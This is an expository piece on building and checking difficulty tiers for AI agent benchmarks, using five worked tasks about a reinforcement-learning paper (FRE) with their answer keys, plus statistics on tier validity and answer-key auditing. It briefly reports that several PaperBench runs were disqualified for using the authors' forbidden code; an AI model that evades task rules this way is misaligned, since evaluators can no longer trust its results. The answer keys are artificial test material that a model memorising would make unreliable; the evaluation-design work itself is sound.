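Re-estimation repairs outdated labels and lets testers add new questions without losing the comparison with old scores. It doesn't work if the new agents answer all the shared questions correctly, because the results would show only that the questions are now too easy. If most of the shared questions have leaked, the shift will be wrong, and the new agents will appear to have improved more than they have. Re-estimation also can't correct a wrong answer key, although a negative value of a can help testers find one.

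The method needs results for individual questions, but many leaderboards publish only averages. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published a table for Humanity's Last Exam that covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, with 39% of the cells filled. IRT can handle these gaps if results are missing for reasons unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly. But each question has results from only about seven models, so the standard error of its estimated difficulty would be at least about 0.7.

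Humanity's First Exam relies on new questions to stay difficult. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a public contest, open until December 15, offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and that the winning entries should help shape future versions. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which makes leaks less likely. If the next version keeps some of those private prompts, researchers could use them to compare its scores with the current ones.

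## Building a set of difficulty tiers for one paper and checking it

*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the robot-training method from PaperBench's published rubric excerpt. Tasks based on the paper can range from looking up a number to rebuilding an experiment.

Functional reward encoding (FRE) trains a robot on recordings of movement that have no goals attached. The training program therefore generates random reward functions, rules that score each state of the robot (a snapshot of its position and movement). An encoder network compresses 32 states and their rewards into a short code, and a decoder network uses that code to predict the rewards of other states. A controller then learns to earn high rewards given any code. To set a new goal, a person only has to supply 32 scored states.

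### Five tasks and their answers

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a value | Into how many bins does the encoder sort rewards? | 32 |
| 2. Combine two passages | Why does FRE average 52.8 on the maze tests in one table and 47.3 in another? | One averages six tests, and the other counts three of them as one |
| 3. Explain a design choice | Why does the decoder predict rewards for different states from those the encoder received? | So that the code captures the rule behind the rewards, not just the 32 samples |
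| 4. Predict the effect of a change | If training left out linear reward functions, which group of maze tests would suffer most? | Moving in a given direction |
| 5. Implement and rerun | Build FRE from the text and rerun the test of moving in a given direction | An average between 41 and 69 over five training runs |

An agent can get Task 1 right for the wrong reason, even though the task looks trivial. The answer, 32, is in an appendix table, in the row for the number of reward embeddings. The same number also appears as the number of bins for the robot's coordinates in the maze, the number of scored states the encoder receives, and the size of a layer in some of the networks that generate random rewards. The grader should therefore ask for the table row as well as the number.

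For task 2, the agent has to notice that both tables list the same scores for the same agent. The maze tests cover reaching a goal, moving in a given direction, following a random pattern of rewards, and three set paths. The two averages are

(48.8 + 55.2 + 21.3 + 67.2 + 60.0 + 64.4) / 6 = 52.8

(48.8 + 55.2 + 21.3 + 63.8) / 4 = 47.3

where 63.8 is the score for the three paths together. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the agent can't copy the answer. "The second table comes from a different training run" sounds plausible but is wrong.

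Task 3 is about a choice that Frans and colleagues call crucial, though they don't explain what would go wrong otherwise. If the decoder only had to predict the rewards that the encoder had just received, the code could simply store them. A reader could look up the answer to a similar question, why the researchers stop training the encoder before they train the controller, because they state that each reward function's code has to stay the same while the controller learns.

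Task 4 needs an edited copy of the paper, because Frans and colleagues ran this experiment and reported the results. Without linear functions, the score for moving in a given direction fell from 55.2 to 5.1, while no other group changed by more than about 5 points. An agent can predict this drop because a linear reward function is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the robot's state, and a reward for moving north, for example, can be a weighted sum of its velocities. The grader should require this reasoning, since a guess would be right one time in four.

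A similar question about the small random networks, another type of reward function, would have an unreliable answer key. Leaving them out lowered the average from 47.3 to 46.9, but each average varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks helped.

Task 5 needs a range of acceptable scores, because training the same program again gives a different score. Frans and colleagues trained five times and got an average of 55.2, with a standard deviation of 8. If new runs vary in the same way, 95% of correct attempts should fall within

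55.2 ± 2.78 × 8 × √(1/5 + 1/m)

where m is the number of new runs, and 2.78 allows for the small number of original runs. With one new run, the range is 31 to 80. That is too wide, since an agent that forgot the linear functions would still pass about 15% of the time. With five runs, the range narrows to 41 to 69 and such an agent would almost always fail, but the training costs five times as much.

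The choice of test also matters. For reaching a goal, the range for a single run is 31 to 67. An older method that can only learn to reach goals averaged 40, which falls within that range, so an agent could build the wrong method and still pass.

If the agent could use the authors' code, task 5 would become a reproduction task. The instructions in *Code for "Unsupervised Zero-Shot RL via Functional Reward Representations"* give a single command that starts the maze experiment once the software is installed. PaperBench forbids this code, and three of its ten disqualified runs were attempts at this paper.

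### Four labels for each task

The next table labels each task in four ways. The human times and model success rates are illustrative, not measured. The times are for a machine-learning researcher who has just read the paper.

| Task | Evidence needed | Human time (illustrative) | Model success (illustrative) | Certainty of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward bins | One table row | 2 minutes | 98% | High: PaperBench's rubric, which an author checked, gives the same number |
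| 2. Two averages | Two tables and a calculation | 15 minutes | 95% | Very high: the arithmetic settles it |
| 3. Separate states | One passage and general knowledge | 5 minutes | 85% | Moderate: the key is an inference |
| 4. No linear functions | Descriptions of the training and the tests | 10 minutes | 65% | High: the researchers ran the experiment |
| 5. Rebuild and rerun | The whole paper, a computer and training data | 3 days | 10% | Moderate: it depends on the accepted range |

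Some real results exist for task 5, but they cover the whole paper. The rubric has 437 leaves: 306 for code, 124 for execution and only 7 for results. Starace and colleagues report an average score of 31.3% for o1 with IterativeAgent and 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent. Those scores include partial credit, so they can't replace the 10% in the table, which is the share of attempts that land in the accepted range.

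The labels put the tasks in different orders. Task 2 takes a person longer than tasks 3 and 4 because it involves comparing two tables and trying different sums, but it is easier for models than either of them. Task 3 is quick for people and fairly easy for models, but its answer key is among the least certain. If an agent fails it, a person should read the agent's answer before concluding that the agent misunderstood the method.

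### What one tier would hide

Suppose a test builder merges the labels and calls task 1 easy, tasks 2 and 3 medium, and tasks 4 and 5 hard. The model in the table would average 37.5% on the hard tier. A second model that succeeded on 35% of attempts at task 4 and 40% at task 5 would have the same average. But the second model would be far more useful for rebuilding experiments, and the first for predicting what a change would do.

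PaperArena's results show that this happens in practice. As single agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar overall scores, 36.1% and 34.2%. But Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the ability they required, which revealed differences that labels of easy, medium and hard can't show. On questions about figures and other visual material, Gemini scored 40.0% and Claude 32.6%. On questions that required searching a database, Gemini scored 33.3% and Claude 41.1%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which can't process images itself, scored 12.5% on the visual questions and 32.9% on the database ones.

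In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) review 445 language model benchmarks and recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately. For GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they suggest labeling how much reading comprehension and how much logical reasoning each problem requires. They accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

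A test builder can keep the separate labels and base the tiers on whichever one suits the purpose. The time people take to answer is a sensible basis for deciding what work to delegate, and model success is useful for choosing questions that separate current models. Uncertainty about the answer key should not count toward difficulty, because it makes a question look harder than it is. Model success should be recorded with the names of the models and the date they were tested.

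### Whether labelers agree

At least two people should label the questions independently, without seeing how models performed. Suppose they sort 100 questions into three tiers and agree on 70. They would agree on about a third by choosing at random, so their agreement beyond chance is

(0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.55

Experts often do no better on judgments like these. Two reviewers in the study by Bean and colleagues independently classified the same 46 benchmark papers, and their average agreement on a similar scale was 0.524.

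Each label needs its own agreement figure. Two people will probably agree that task 2 requires two tables, but they may disagree about whether that makes it medium or hard. In that case, the evidence label is usable, but the tier needs a clearer definition. For human time, the equivalent check is to time several people and report how much their times differ.

### Whether success falls, and how many questions that takes

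If the tiers work, success should fall from easy to medium to hard, both for people and for models that had no part in choosing the questions. A small tier can show such a fall by chance. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

PaperArena has 27 hard multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6 of them correctly as a single agent. That is a score of 22% with a standard error of 8 points, so its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 38%. These are its results on all the multiple-choice questions:

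| Tier | Correct answers | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22 of 38 | 57.9% | 8.0 points |
| Medium | 25 of 61 | 41.0% | 6.3 points |
| Hard | 6 of 27 | 22.2% | 8.0 points |

The gaps between neighboring tiers are 17 and 19 points, each with a standard error of about 10 (for example, √(8.0² + 6.3²)), so either gap alone could be due to chance. The 36-point gap between easy and hard is about three times its standard error, so it is much more convincing.

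Comparisons between agents have the same problem. With a manager delegating to other agents, Gemini answered 9 of the 27 hard questions correctly instead of 6. Even if it kept all six correct answers and added three, this would be weak evidence that the manager helps. When two equally good systems differ on three questions, one of them will get all three right a quarter of the time.

With all question formats combined, the order of PaperArena's tiers is very clear for agents. The best agent scored 44 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones, a gap about ten times its standard error. The evidence is weaker for people, who correctly answered 36 of 40 easy questions and 48 of 63 hard ones, a gap of 14 points with a standard error of 7. Their scores on easy and medium questions differed by only 4 points, with a standard error of 6, so medium questions may be no harder for people than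 easy ones.

Test builders can work out in advance how many questions they need. If the true success rate falls from 50% in one tier to 35% in the next, a test with about 170 questions in each tier would detect the fall four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Halving a standard error takes four times as many questions.

One paper can't supply that many good questions, so five tasks about FRE can illustrate a set of tiers but not validate it. Results on questions about the same paper also tend to be related. If each paper supplies k questions whose results have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth about

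n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With five questions per paper and a correlation of 0.2, 170 questions are worth about 94.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Rechecking the answer keys

When strong models or people fail a question, someone should check it for faults before it goes into the hard tier. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists four common ones: a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and testing something other than the intended skill.

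All four problems could easily appear in a test on the FRE paper. If the answer key included the claim that the small random networks raise the average score, the evidence would be a difference of 0.4 points. A strict text match on task 4 could reject "going north, south, east or west" when the key is "directional". The question "For how many steps does the encoder train?" is ambiguous because the answer is 150,000 in the maze and a million in the other experiments. Task 1 would test keyword search if the grader accepted 32 without the table row.

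Checking every question by hand is slow, but models' answers can help experts choose which questions to review. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that flags questions with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass. Experts then decide whether the flagged questions are faulty.

Badly written questions also tend to end up in the hard tier. *BenchMarker* (2026) estimated question difficulty with item response theory and found that questions with writing flaws were generally harder for models. In AQUA, a set of algebra problems, the average difficulty was 0.24 for questions with at least two flaws and −0.25 for the rest. The flawed questions may have covered harder material, so the writing doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

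Models can't reliably fix flawed questions by rewriting them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an attempt to repair questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model, but the checking program found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions. No expert confirmed these counts, so a person would still have to check each rewritten question.

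Test builders should also recheck some of the questions that models passed, because a model may share the question writer's mistake and get credit for a wrong answer. If builders correct only the answer keys that models disagreed with, they can raise scores while leaving in place the errors that helped the models.

### Taking the paper away

Testers should run the questions at least once without giving the agent the paper or web access. Newer models may have memorized the FRE paper, which dates from February 2024, or its public code and rubric.

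If an agent answers correctly without the paper, the likely explanation depends on the task. On task 1, it could have remembered the answer or guessed it, since programmers often choose powers of two. On task 3, it probably used general knowledge, because machine-learning researchers routinely test a network on data it hasn't seen. On task 4, it may have worked out the answer from the question. Testers can check whether it remembered the result by also asking for the new score. An agent could reason that the score would fall, but it would be very unlikely to arrive at 5.1 unless it remembered the result.

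Testers can keep questions that an agent can answer without the paper, and report each tier's scores with and without the paper. Removing these questions would be another form of adversarial filtering, with the same bias against the model that did the screening.

For task 1, they can also give the agent a copy of the paper with altered numbers. They would replace each kind of 32 with a different number throughout the text, so that the answer reveals its likely source:

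| Agent's answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| 24 | The correct table row |
| 40 | The number of scored states the encoder receives |
| 48 | The bins for the robot's coordinates |
| 56 | The layer in the random reward networks |
| 32 | Memory, or a guess |

This works for stated values but not for task 2, where changing a score would also change the averages, or for task 5, where changing a setting could make the experiment fail.
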